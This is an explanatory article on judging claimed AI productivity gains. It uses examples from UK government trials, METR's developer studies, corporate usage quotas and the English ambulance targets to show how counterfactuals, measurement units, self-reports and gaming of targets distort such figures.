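# How far to trust organisations' own measurements of AI productivity gains

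## What a claimed AI productivity gain is

Companies, governments and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish figures for how much AI has raised their productivity. These figures usually give the time workers save, or the extra work they do, when they use tools such as chatbots and coding assistants. Investors, ministers and forecasters act on these figures. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), an article by a director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, links the UK's 2025 Spending Review to government estimates of savings and productivity benefits of up to £45 billion a year.

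Three claims show the usual forms. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users in a UK civil service trial of Microsoft's AI office assistant said they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Glean, which sells workplace AI software, announced that AI saves UK workers an average of twelve hours a week, according to UC Today's *Report Finds AI Is Saving Workers 12 Hours a Week* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a staff poll in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI.

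### Productivity and the counterfactual

Productivity is the volume of output divided by the volume of inputs, the common definition, which the OECD also uses. Parker gives the example of two umbrella makers that each earn £200 million. The one that spends £50 million on production is more productive than the one that spends £100 million.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so the only input it counts is labour. It can rise without anyone working harder or better because, as the OECD (2019) points out, it depends largely on the equipment, software and organisation around the worker. This matters for AI because the tool is also an input. If an office replaces £200 of staff time with £500 of computing and produces the same output, its labour productivity rises but its overall productivity falls. Labour productivity alone therefore overstates the gain from AI whenever the tool is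 expensive.

A claimed gain compares two quantities. One is what people produced with AI, or how long they took, and somebody can count or time that. The other is what the same people would have produced over the same period without AI, which evaluators call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, since the period happened only once. As Frontier Economics (2024), a consultancy, put it in a review for the UK's public research funder, evaluators have to estimate it. So:

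gain = output with AI (observed) ÷ output without AI (estimated)

A claimed time saving is the estimated minutes a task would have taken without AI minus the observed minutes with it. A small error in the estimate can therefore become a large error in the saving. Suppose a letter takes 8 minutes to write with AI, and the writer believes it would have taken 12 without. The claimed saving is 4 minutes. If the letter would really have taken 10 minutes, the true saving is 2, so overestimating the time without AI by a fifth has doubled the claimed saving.

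A survey may not measure even how long work takes with the tool. The civil servants in the Copilot trial chose a range of minutes saved per day from a list, rather than timing tasks with and without Copilot. Each answer was therefore a single guess about how long the work took with the tool and how long it would have taken without it.

### From use to value

There are several steps between a worker opening an AI tool and an organisation being better off, and a gain can shrink at each one. Suppose an office has ten caseworkers who together write 100 letters a day. Each letter takes 12 minutes, so letters fill two hours of each person's eight-hour day. The office then buys an AI writing tool.

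1. **Use.** Eight of the ten caseworkers open the tool every day.
2. **Activity.** They generate 300 drafts a day, three times the number of letters they used to write.
3. **Time saved.** A finished letter now takes 8 minutes on average. At 100 letters a day, that frees 40 minutes per person.
4. **Finished output.** Staff spend half of the freed time on more letters and send 125 a day. The other half drains away into email and small delays. Letters were a quarter of the office's work, so its total output rises by about 6 per cent.
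5. **Value after all costs.** Some letters contain mistakes, which a colleague has to put right the following month. The office also pays for licences and training. The gain ends up somewhere below 6 per cent.

The manager of this office could truthfully announce 80 per cent adoption, three times as many drafts, letters written in a third less time, or a 6 per cent rise in output. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* sets out a similar sequence for public services, from the resources committed to what staff deliver to long-term results.

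Most published figures measure only use, activity or time saved. The Copilot and Glean figures are both time savings. Anthropic also publishes a count of the code its engineers add to the company's codebase, which measures activity. Its staff poll covers output but relies on respondents' own judgement of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute found the same pattern when it reviewed claims about the UK public sector. According to *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026), most studies covered time or cost savings and left out better services or workers' wellbeing, and many savings estimates did not properly account for the technology's lifetime cost.

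Stopping early usually makes the gain look bigger than it is, but it can also hide a gain. If the caseworkers' letters become clearer and fewer people ring up to ask what they mean, the office gains something that a count of letters doesn't include. The same goes for work that nobody would have attempted before. Anthropic, for example, describes staff using Claude for clean-up jobs they had long put off.

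The later links also depend on decisions that have little to do with the software. Parker describes research with social workers who used AI to transcribe their conversations. The social workers hoped to spend the saved time on their relationships with clients, and thought their practice could improve. Some managers implied they might raise caseloads instead. Parker notes that higher caseloads could still count as a productivity gain, unless the added stress drove social workers out of the job or cut into the time they spend on quality and safety.

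### How evaluators estimate the missing half

In a randomised trial, the evaluator chooses at random who gets the tool. This makes the two groups alike on average in skill, workload and enthusiasm, and in respects that nobody thought to measure. The group without the tool can then stand in for the counterfactual. The UK guidance on AI urges evaluators to consider this method seriously because an organisation can easily switch access to software on and off. The organisation can randomise who gets the tool, who gets it first, or who receives training and encouragement to use it.

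Trials have their own errors. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's manual on evaluation, warns about contamination, where the two groups mix. With AI, this happens when people in the group without the tool use a chatbot on their own phones, which makes the measured gain too small. A trial of last year's model may also be a poor guide to this year's, and will tend to understate the current effect where the models have improved.

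A before-and-after comparison uses the past as the counterfactual. The organisation measures output before and after it introduces AI, and credits AI with the change. UK government guidance on the quality of evaluations calls this a weak estimate when there is no comparison group, especially with only one measurement on each side, because other things may have changed in the meantime. A reorganisation in the same month could push the figure up, and a hiring freeze could push it down. A long record beforehand makes coincidence a less likely explanation. For example, Anthropic's before-and-after count of code per engineer stayed flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025. The count doesn't show whether eight times as much code is eight times as useful.

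A survey estimate comes from asking people what difference AI made to them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. It says surveys are cheap and broad and can cover questions that would be hard to study otherwise, but that respondents struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. It also notes that published survey estimates of AI's effect have tended to be higher than those from experiments, though the size of the gap is hard to determine.

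Any result based on a limited number of people is partly due to chance. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. Suppose a trial finds that caseworkers with AI write letters 20 per cent faster, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 per cent slower to 45 per cent faster. The method used to calculate this interval would produce a range containing the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. The range includes zero, so the data are compatible with a tool that has no effect and with one that has a large effect. Halving the width of the range takes roughly four times as many people. The *Magenta Book* cautions that small studies can miss real effects and report effects that do not exist.

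A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If 10,000 people all overestimate their savings by half, the interval around their average will be very narrow, but the average will still be too high.

It also does not cover selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks measured differ from those the claim is about. Only about 2 per cent of the people whom METR emailed took part in its survey, and METR accepts that significant selection bias is plausible. People who like AI may be readier to answer questions about it, which would push the average up. In a trial, workers who depend on AI may refuse to join because they could lose access to it, which would leave the evaluator measuring those who gain least. Gains are so unevenly spread that including or missing a few people can shift the average. In a survey of US adults in the summer of 2026, Lazer,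 Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found that 9 per cent of workers accounted for more than half of the hours that respondents said AI saved them.

### Who publishes the figures

Firms that adopt AI have spent money on it and want investors to approve. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*, cites a count of 374 S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI on earnings calls over about a year, most of them in wholly positive terms. In a separate survey of about 6,000 executives, nearly 90 per cent of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The two groups differ, so the results need not conflict, but executives on earnings calls are speaking to shareholders, unlike those answering an economists' survey. A firm can also benefit from reporting a low gain, for instance when staff ask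 for a share of it or a software supplier wants to raise its price.

Governments have budgets to justify, and the UK government's press release on the Copilot trial presented the result as part of an effort to save £45 billion. The 26-minute saving later reappeared in an official framework for appraising digital spending, according to Digital Watch's *Government Digital Service and DSIT publish Digital and Data Benefits framework*. A department defending its headcount, however, has reason to prefer a small saving.

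AI vendors' incentives almost all favour reporting larger gains. Microsoft publicised the government's result for Microsoft's own product and converted the minutes into nearly two weeks a year per person. Vendors that fund studies or supply the tools can also influence findings before publication, which Parker calls "mark(et)ing their own homework". Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* reports that the Institute shares this concern about vendor influence.

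Consultancies can benefit from reporting both a large potential gain from AI and companies' failure to achieve it, because the gap gives clients a reason to hire them. McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* repeats the firm's 2023 estimate that existing technology could in principle automate 60 to 70 per cent of all working hours, and adds that companies often lose the gains when they deploy AI without a clear focus on benefits.

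AI laboratories have the most complicated interests. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, released its figures while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and calling for a pause in AI development. Anthropic said only that it wanted the world to have the option of a pause that all the leading developers could verify. A high figure helps with both the share sale and the case for a pause, because it suggests that the product is valuable and the danger urgent. A laboratory that wanted to avoid regulation might prefer a low figure.

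These figures can still be useful, and often the interested party is the only one with the data. Outsiders cannot count the code that Anthropic's engineers add, though they can ask how Anthropic counted it. Admissions that cut against the publisher's interest deserve more weight than the headline claim. Anthropic wrote that its eightfold figure for code was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, and the Government Digital Service conceded that it could not identify how staff spent the time they saved. Glean reported that workers lose about 6.3 of the twelve hours they save to managing the AI. That seems similarly candid, although a software company may also have a remedy to sell.

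If we know which way a figure is biased, we can use it as a limit. The 26 minutes a day that civil servants reported saving is about 6 per cent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If they overstated their savings, as people in surveys tend to, then anyone planning on a 20 per cent gain from the same tool has good reason to drop the plan, unless they expect a large improvement in quality or a much better version of the software. Repeating a flawed poll can also be informative. If staff exaggerate by the same proportion each time, the exaggeration doesn't affect the percentage growth between polls, though nobody can be sure that the proportion stays the same.

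Someone who has to act on a claimed gain can check it in order. The first question is what the organisation measured, because gains in code, minutes and value can differ several-fold. The next questions are who made the estimate and whether they timed anything, then which people, tasks and costs they left out. After that come the quality of the work and any costs that arose after the measuring stopped. For an ordinary company or government figure, the last question is whether the saved time became output for the organisation as a whole. An AI laboratory's claim about its own research needs one more check, on computing power, because the research depends on that as well as on people. A forecast of AI progress that starts from such a claim is only as reliable as the answers to these questions.

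## Which quantity the organisation measured

Organisations report AI gains in at least six different units, and converting one into another requires assumptions that publishers seldom state. Licences, tokens and agent running time measure what the organisation consumes. Other units measure what it produces, such as lines of code or finished documents. The remaining two are hours saved and the value of the work.

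### What each measure can show

A licence count gives the number of people allowed to use a tool, and the number who actually use it may be lower. Token counts are closer to actual use. A token is a small piece of text, about three quarters of a word, that a model reads or writes, and AI companies generally charge by the token. A token count can show how heavily people use the tool, but not whether the work was worth doing. Tokens are also an input, so a firm whose token use triples while its output stays flat has become less productive.

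For part of 2026, many firms treated high token counts as a sign of success. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) describes executives who promoted heavy token use as the mark of a strong employee. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. Cost then became a concern. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees' AI Use Because It's Too Expensive* draws on leaked messages from half a dozen companies, at least one of which had seen its AI spending triple to more than $15 million a month. Spending also depends on which model people pick. A Bain consultant told ABC News that many users chose one of the more capable models for everything, including emails. If those users switched to a cheaper model, spending would fall and the emails would be much the same.

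Agent running time has a similar weakness. An AI agent carries out a task of many steps with little supervision, and one person can run several at once. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explains that OpenAI's 2026 figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday means 24.8 hours of summed running time for every eight-hour day, and does not establish a threefold rise in productivity. The time agents spend trying to fix a bug counts towards the total whether or not they succeed, and an improved model that finishes in half the time lowers the total.

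Lines of code are at least a product, and they are easy to count, but a line may be worth less when a machine writes it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, lists several reasons, including verbosity. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, ten developers completed some coding tasks with AI and others without. They added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, so verbosity might explain all of a reported doubling of code or only a small part of it. People also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and some write more because it has become fun. All of this makes the count too high, but it can also be too low, because a programmer who spends the day removing 500 redundant lines adds nothing to a count of lines added.

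Counts of finished tasks or documents come closer to what customers and colleagues use, but tasks vary in size. A team that splits every change into three smaller ones triples its count, and a thirty-page report adds the same to the count as a half-page note. The mix of tasks can also change. In an update on its developer trials, METR (2026) reported that some developers attempted different kinds of task once they had AI agents, choosing work that suited the tools, so differences in time might not match differences in value. Counts are most trustworthy where the unit is standard and someone other than the workers decides which tasks they get. A benefits office that clears 10 per cent more claims has probably done about 10 per cent more work, provided the claims are as hard as before and staff decide them as well as they did before.

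Hours saved appeal to finance departments because multiplying them by a wage gives a sum of money. This calculation assumes that people put the freed hours to use. *AI productivity gains are real but so is bad management* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, in which 42 per cent said AI saved them eight hours a week. Half said they were not using the saved time for more strategic work.

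Organisations want value, but few jobs, such as sales, have a direct measure of it in money. In other jobs, somebody has to judge the value of the work or infer it from how people choose to spend their time.

### Speed uplift and value uplift

Speed uplift is how many times longer a set of tasks would have taken without AI. Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI than without it. AI speeds up some tasks more than others, and people change how they divide their time in response, so the speed figure depends on which tasks the evaluator timed. If AI sped up every task by the same factor, the two measures would normally agree. In METR's 2026 survey, the median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value.

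Suppose an analyst spends 30 hours a week on analysis and 10 on charts. AI makes her analysis 1.25 times faster and her charts 10 times faster, and she still divides her time the same way.

The evaluator could time the old task set, meaning the work she did in a week before AI. The analysis that took 30 hours now takes 24, and the charts that took 10 hours take 1:

old tasks: 40 ÷ (24 + 1) = 1.6 times

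Or the evaluator could time the new task set, the work she does in a week now. Her 30 hours of analysis would have taken 37.5 hours without AI, and her 10 hours of charts would have taken 100:

new tasks: (37.5 + 100) ÷ 40 = 3.4 times

Neither figure is the increase in what her week is worth. A common way to estimate that is the time-share rule, which raises each speed-up to the power of that task's share of her time and multiplies the results:

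value: 1.25^0.75 × 10^0.25 = 1.18 × 1.78 = 2.1 times

Her employer could announce 1.6, 2.1 or 3.4 without getting any arithmetic wrong.

The rule comes from an assumption economists call Cobb-Douglas, under which each extra chart adds less value than the one before, so ten times as many charts are worth much less than ten times as much. The weight on charts is a quarter because she spent a quarter of her week on them when they were slow to make, which is evidence of how much they mattered. The assumption also implies that a worker's time split won't change when one task speeds up. Her split stayed the same, so the rule suits her case.

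Kwa applies the same rule to counts of output. If a programmer spends half the week coding and now produces four times as much equally useful code, value rises by the square root of four, or 2 times. If half of that code is padding, useful code has only doubled and value rises 1.4 times.

### What happens when the time split moves

Many workers do change how they spend their time, and the gain then depends on how easily one kind of work can stand in for another. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, worked out the range in a draft, Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*. Suppose AI makes some tasks five times faster, and those tasks take up 10 per cent of a person's time. The gain in total output is:

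| How well other work can replace the sped-up tasks | 10% share measured before AI | 10% share measured after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (fixed proportions) | 8.7% | 40% |
| Poorly | 12% | 26% |
| Moderately (time-share rule) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Well | 40% | 8.7% |
| Perfectly | 400% | not possible |

The same statement, "five times faster on a tenth of the job", could mean a gain of 9 per cent or of 40. A reader can narrow this down by finding out whether the tenth was measured before or after the speed-up. Cunningham shows that a reader who has the time shares from both before and after can work out how easily the tasks replace one another, and hence the gain. The distinction matters little for small speed-ups. Tasks that fill half the week and become 1.1 times faster add about 5 per cent in every row of the table except perfect replacement, where they add 10 per cent.

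Even with the right formula, an organisation may measure the speed-up on one set of tasks and the share of work on another. In 2025 two Anthropic researchers, Tamkin and McCrory, used a logarithmic version of the time-share rule to estimate that Claude could raise productivity across the economy by about 17 per cent. They found that people used Claude for about 11 per cent of tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time for those tasks by 80 per cent. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, argues that the estimate is probably too high. The 80 per cent comes from requests that people chose to bring to Claude, such as translating a paragraph, while the 11 per cent covers whole categories of work, such as everything a translator does with written material. If people bring Claude the parts it does best, it saves less time on the rest of the category.

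### Old and new baskets

Statisticians who measure inflation have the same difficulty. A price index compares what a basket of goods costs at old and new prices, and the result depends on whether the basket holds what households bought before prices changed or afterwards. In the analyst's case, the time a task takes plays the role of its price. The 1.6 corresponds to an old-basket index, called a Laspeyres index, and the 3.4 to a new-basket index, called a Paasche index. The economist A. A. Konüs showed in 1924 that under certain conditions the true change in the cost of living lies between the two. METR applies this to AI, where uplift on old tasks is at most the uplift in value, which is at most the uplift on new tasks.

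With AI, the analyst could repeat her old week's work in 25 hours and spend the other 15 on more of the same mix, which would give her 1.6 times as much of everything. If she picks a different mix, she must think it is worth at least that much, so the gain is at least 1.6. Without AI, she could have produced a scaled-down version of her new week, at 1/3.4 of the size. She chose her old week instead, so it must have been worth at least 1/3.4 of the new one, and the gain is at most 3.4.

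This argument holds only if doubling the amount of every task doubles the value, a condition that Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) state precisely in *Formal Uplift*. The worker must also choose tasks for their value and know how much AI speeds up each one.

The range between the two limits is narrow when AI helps a little and wide when it makes one task much faster. In METR's example, an engineer spends half of each day on documents and half on changes to code. If AI doubles the speed of the code changes, the gain is 33 per cent measured on the old tasks and 50 per cent measured on the new ones. If AI makes the code changes five times faster, those gains are 67 and 200 per cent, and the gain in value is 124 per cent.

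The new-task figure has no upper limit. In METR's example, an academic uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes four hours of a 40-hour week, the speed uplift for the whole week is 3.9, even if AI doesn't help in the other 36 hours. Cunningham and his colleagues call this a "Cadillac task", a luxury that people take up only because it now takes so little time. Cunningham compares it to a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99 per cent. Someone who used to buy no gold and now spends 1 per cent of their income on it would have needed twice the income to afford the same shopping at the old price, but they are nowhere near twice as well off. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one from a single request. He had built almost none before, which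 Cunningham and Whitfill take as evidence that he didn't value them much.

Value can also fall below both figures, because people do some tasks for reasons other than their worth. Suppose the analyst enjoys making charts with AI and lets them take over, so that she now spends 10 hours on analysis and 30 on charts. The old-task figure is still 1.6, since it depends only on what she used to do. The new-task figure climbs to 7.8. But she now completes well under half as much analysis as before, and analysis carried three quarters of the weight:

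value: (12.5 ÷ 30)^0.75 × (300 ÷ 10)^0.25 = 0.52 × 2.34 = 1.2 times

The more of her week an employee wastes on charts, the higher the new-task figure becomes. An organisation that surveys staff about the speed of their current work cannot detect this from the answers.

Enjoyment is only one cause. METR points out that people act on the speed-up they think they get, which may be wrong, and that they spend some of their time learning a tool that will be more useful later, which makes this month's value look low compared with what the tool will eventually bring. Value can also exceed both figures if AI makes the work better but no quicker, as when it alerts an analyst to a serious error.

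### When a measure becomes a target

Once managers reward a measure, people change what they do to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control, as happened when the British government tried to control inflation through targets for the money supply. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026) quotes the popular version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...".

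A large Chinese medical-device company gave about 5,000 office, research and sales staff an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8 per cent tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to make 200 queries a month, with a warning for a first failure and a fine of about 2 per cent of monthly pay for repeated ones. By the end of June 59 per cent had used the assistant at least once, so the rule got more people to try it.

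Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) had the text and time of every query for *When Less Is More*, details that most employers' published figures lack. They found that 12 per cent of active users submitted exactly 200 queries in a month and 95 per cent submitted no more than 220. Thirty-one per cent of the queries were repeats or unrelated to work. Staff also rushed at the end of the month, when each working day accounted for 7 to 8 per cent of the month's queries, compared with about 3 per cent a day in the first half.

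In July the head office cut the quota to 100, but some branches read the memo announcing the change as optional. Nineteen branches switched at once, others followed later, and fifteen kept the old quota until the end of the year. The researchers could therefore compare branches under different quotas in the same month. Lowering the quota reduced queries by 30 per cent, and repeats and off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the fall. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 per cent. The sales estimate is less certain than the query counts, since it covers only eight branches and its margin of error runs from about 1 to 13 per cent. Even so, a manager who judged the tool by queries would have seen a 30 per cent decline while sales were rising.

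Something similar happened at technology firms in the United States in 2026. Meta ran a leaderboard of AI users. Amazon tracked its employees' use until some of them ran bots on useless tasks to raise their numbers, as Rogelberg recounts. Amazon then dropped the tracking, and a senior vice-president told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use, according to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026). Amazon's guidance in October urged engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and the business, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). Press accounts can establish that staff gamed these measures but not how much, and the Chinese query logs are much better evidence of that. They also suggest that use figures from any firm with a quota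 or a leaderboard will be too high.

Gaming a measure does not make the whole gain false, as the English ambulance service shows. From around 2001 the government expected ambulance trusts to reach 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. The target counted towards a public star rating, and chief executives could lose their jobs over a poor one. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that three trusts met the target in the year before the ratings, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Inspectors found odd jumps at eight minutes in the distribution of response times. In around a third of trusts, staff had "corrected" times of just over eight minutes to just under. The inspectors estimated that the worst of this improved a trust's result by at most 6 percentage points, whereas the overall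 rise was up to 20. Wales had the same target without the public ranking, and stayed below 60 per cent.

Trusts could also improve their figures without altering times. They decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the proportion varied fivefold between trusts, which Bevan and Hamblin regard as the more troubling problem. Response times for less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target, barely improved. Controllers also sent whichever vehicles would stop the clock. NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017) describes three or four vehicles going to a single call, and bikes or cars reaching patients they could not carry to hospital. More than a million patients a year then waited for a second vehicle, and the figures left out that wait. Since 2017 the clock has stopped only when the most appropriate vehicle arrives. Moullin (2018), in *Flawed targets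 and the ambulance service*, considers the new measure better but still flawed, because a crew could arrive on time and do little.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, argue that when reported performance meets a target, neither government nor the public can tell real success from gaming. That is true of the headline percentage, but in both cases the gaming was visible in the individual records, as a spike at eight minutes and a spike at 200 queries. Anyone assessing a company's AI figures can ask to see how they are spread across people and days. A cluster just past a threshold is a reason to distrust the average.

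### Questions to put to a headline number

Tokens, licences and agent hours are inputs, so a rise in them is a rise in cost until someone shows what they produced. A rise in lines, tasks or documents is hard to interpret without knowing whether the typical one is still the same size and as useful as before. If anyone's pay or ranking depends on the unit measured, some gaming is likely.

The result also depends on the baseline period. A firm that measures growth in AI use from the month before it imposed a quota will report a very large increase, while one that measures from three months afterwards will report very little. The period matters for time shares too, as the table above shows, because a task that took a tenth of the week before AI can imply a very different gain from one that takes a tenth of the week now.

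The denominator is easy to overlook. Output per employee, per user of the tool and per hour can move in different directions, and a figure per user leaves out everyone who gave up on the tool. Kwa notes that Anthropic divides its code output by the number of people who contributed any code in the previous twelve months. That average falls if sales staff start to write a little code, and rises if occasional coders stop, even though nobody has become more productive.

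Finally, the meaning of a figure depends on which tasks the evaluator timed. A figure for tasks that people already did before AI is a reasonable lower limit on value, as long as people spend their time sensibly. A figure for the tasks they do now is usually an upper limit, possibly a very high one. If the publisher of a survey can't say which tasks its figure covers, current tasks are the safer guess, because METR suspects that people asked how much faster they work tend to think of what they do now. The most useful data to request are the hours spent on each kind of work before and after AI, and the speed-up for each. With those numbers, anyone can repeat the analyst's calculation and see how far apart the three answers are.

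## Workers' own estimates of time saved

Few organisations know how long each kind of work took before AI and how long it takes now, so most ask their staff how much time the tool saves. Researchers have only occasionally compared these estimates with measured times.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

The best-known check is a randomised trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

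Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Since the developers had chosen the tasks before the toss, they could not inflate the saving by taking up new jobs that AI made easy. The 246 tasks took two hours each on average. When the developers could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers logged their own hours and usually recorded their screens.

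The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. After finishing, the developers still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent. The economists and machine-learning specialists whom METR asked for forecasts expected a cut of nearly 40 per cent.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. A developer who thinks those 119 minutes were a 20 per cent saving must believe the task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI. Overestimating the unaided time by about half would therefore be enough to produce the whole error.

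The slowdown is less certain than the gap between belief and measurement, because its interval comes close to zero. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the public data and found a slowdown of 19 or 24 per cent, depending on the type of average. Without an adjustment for the slightly harder tasks that chance had put in the AI group, it was 34 per cent. Each task was done only once, with AI or without, so the data can't show exactly how often the tool helped. Lijo could only narrow it to between 3 and 82 per cent of tasks. But all of these averages are slowdowns, whereas the developers reported a 20 per cent saving.

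METR also looked for flaws in its own design. The developers' logged hours were accurate enough. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24 per cent by their own timekeeping and 25 per cent by the length of the recordings. They may have done more work on each task when they had AI, since they wrote 47 per cent more code per hour of forecast work. But that difference could be chance, and those who thought AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others. Several developers felt that the experiment had pushed them to overuse AI, but those who said they used it normally were slowed down by a similar amount.

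The result applies to developers who knew their code very well and worked on old, complicated projects with tools from early 2025. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions, and some complained that the AI didn't know the project's unwritten conventions. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026, and its second experiment, with late-2025 tools, suggested a speed-up of uncertain size. The 19 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of what current tools do. The trial is still the main evidence on how well people judge their own gains, and in 2026 METR knew of no other study that had compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people, using the same measure.

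### Why people misjudge the saving

One suggested reason workers overestimate the time AI saves them is that waiting doesn't feel like work. A developer in METR's trial admitted using Twitter while the AI generated code. But in the screen recordings, waiting took up only about 4 per cent of the time on AI tasks, or 5 of the 119 minutes, so forgetting all of it would not make a slowdown look like a saving. Waiting may matter more with agents, which can run unattended for a long time. In METR's later experiment, some developers found it hard to report their hours because they did unrelated work while an agent ran. The more of the agent's running time a developer counts as work, the slower the tool will look.

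People may also mistake less effort for less time. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, had 836 people do short everyday tasks, such as finding spelling errors, with or without a chatbot. The two groups took about the same time overall, but the chatbot group rated the work 0.6 points less effortful on a seven-point scale. Effort fell noticeably on 15 of the 24 tasks and time on only three. Anyone who judged speed by how hard the work felt would report a saving that didn't exist. The experiment doesn't prove that people do this, because the predictions of time saved came from a separate group who never did the tasks. In METR's trial, one developer said AI tasks "felt like less effort" and another noticed no difference, although 69 per cent of the developers kept using Cursor after the study ended.

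*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a larger set of experiments by the same team on 2,691 people, bears on the most obvious explanation, that people have to imagine the time without AI. On average, participants predicted that a chatbot would save them 56 seconds on a short task, but the actual saving was 7.5 seconds, small enough to be chance. Almost all of the error was in the time with AI, which they predicted would be 43 seconds but was 86. They were about right on the time without AI, predicting 99 seconds when it was 94. They had apparently not allowed for writing the prompt, which took 49 seconds, or for reading the answer. On the easier tasks, the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower.

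Guessing how long work would have taken without AI isn't much of a problem when the task is small and familiar, but it is likely to be a bigger one when an employer asks about a month of varied work. METR's 2026 survey asked people how long last month's work would have taken without AI and what fraction of its value they could have produced without it. The two questions should have given matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably. This makes them unreliable but doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

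Experience with AI doesn't seem to correct the error either. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people use the chatbot for two tasks and then let them choose whether to use it. These people chose it for 44.5 per cent of the next tasks, compared with 28 per cent for those who had started unaided, and were more inclined to believe it was faster.

The last explanation is that people want to justify a tool they asked for or their employer paid for, but there is little direct evidence for this. *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) studied 25 users of GitHub's coding assistant at a Norwegian public agency, where early users had volunteered. None said their productivity had fallen, though some were submitting fewer code changes than before. The researchers suggest that some felt more productive because they expected to. Expectation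 alone may not be enough, however. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people doing a pointing test with a sham AI expected to do better, but afterwards rated their performance no higher than without it. People who like a tool also don't always say it saves them much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) analyses answers from 2,898 engineers, of whom 86 per cent were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, yet about 60 per cent said it saved them less than an hour a week.

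### How large the error is, and whether it is stable

Workers sometimes underestimate the gain. In 2022 Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server, paying them more the faster they finished. Those with GitHub Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a cut of 56 per cent. Copilot's users afterwards estimated the gain at 35 per cent. If they meant 35 per cent more output per hour, the underestimate was larger still, because finishing in 71 minutes instead of 161 raises output per hour by 126 per cent. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot, so the more favourable figure was the vendor's own measurement.

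The control group also gave an estimate after watching a one-minute video about Copilot, and its average was 35 per cent too. Using the tool for over an hour made no difference to the average estimate, which suggests that people were reporting a general impression of AI coding tools.

In one of the two trials, programmers believed that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time, but they were measured as 19 per cent slower. In the other, they believed it had saved them 35 per cent and were measured as 56 per cent quicker. The estimates differed far less than the measured results, as they would if people gave a moderate, respectable-sounding figure whatever the tool had done. Surveys would then overstate the gain where a tool does little and understate it where it does a lot. Two trials with different people, tasks and tools can't establish such a pattern, but they are enough to rule out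 a standard discount, such as halving whatever staff report.

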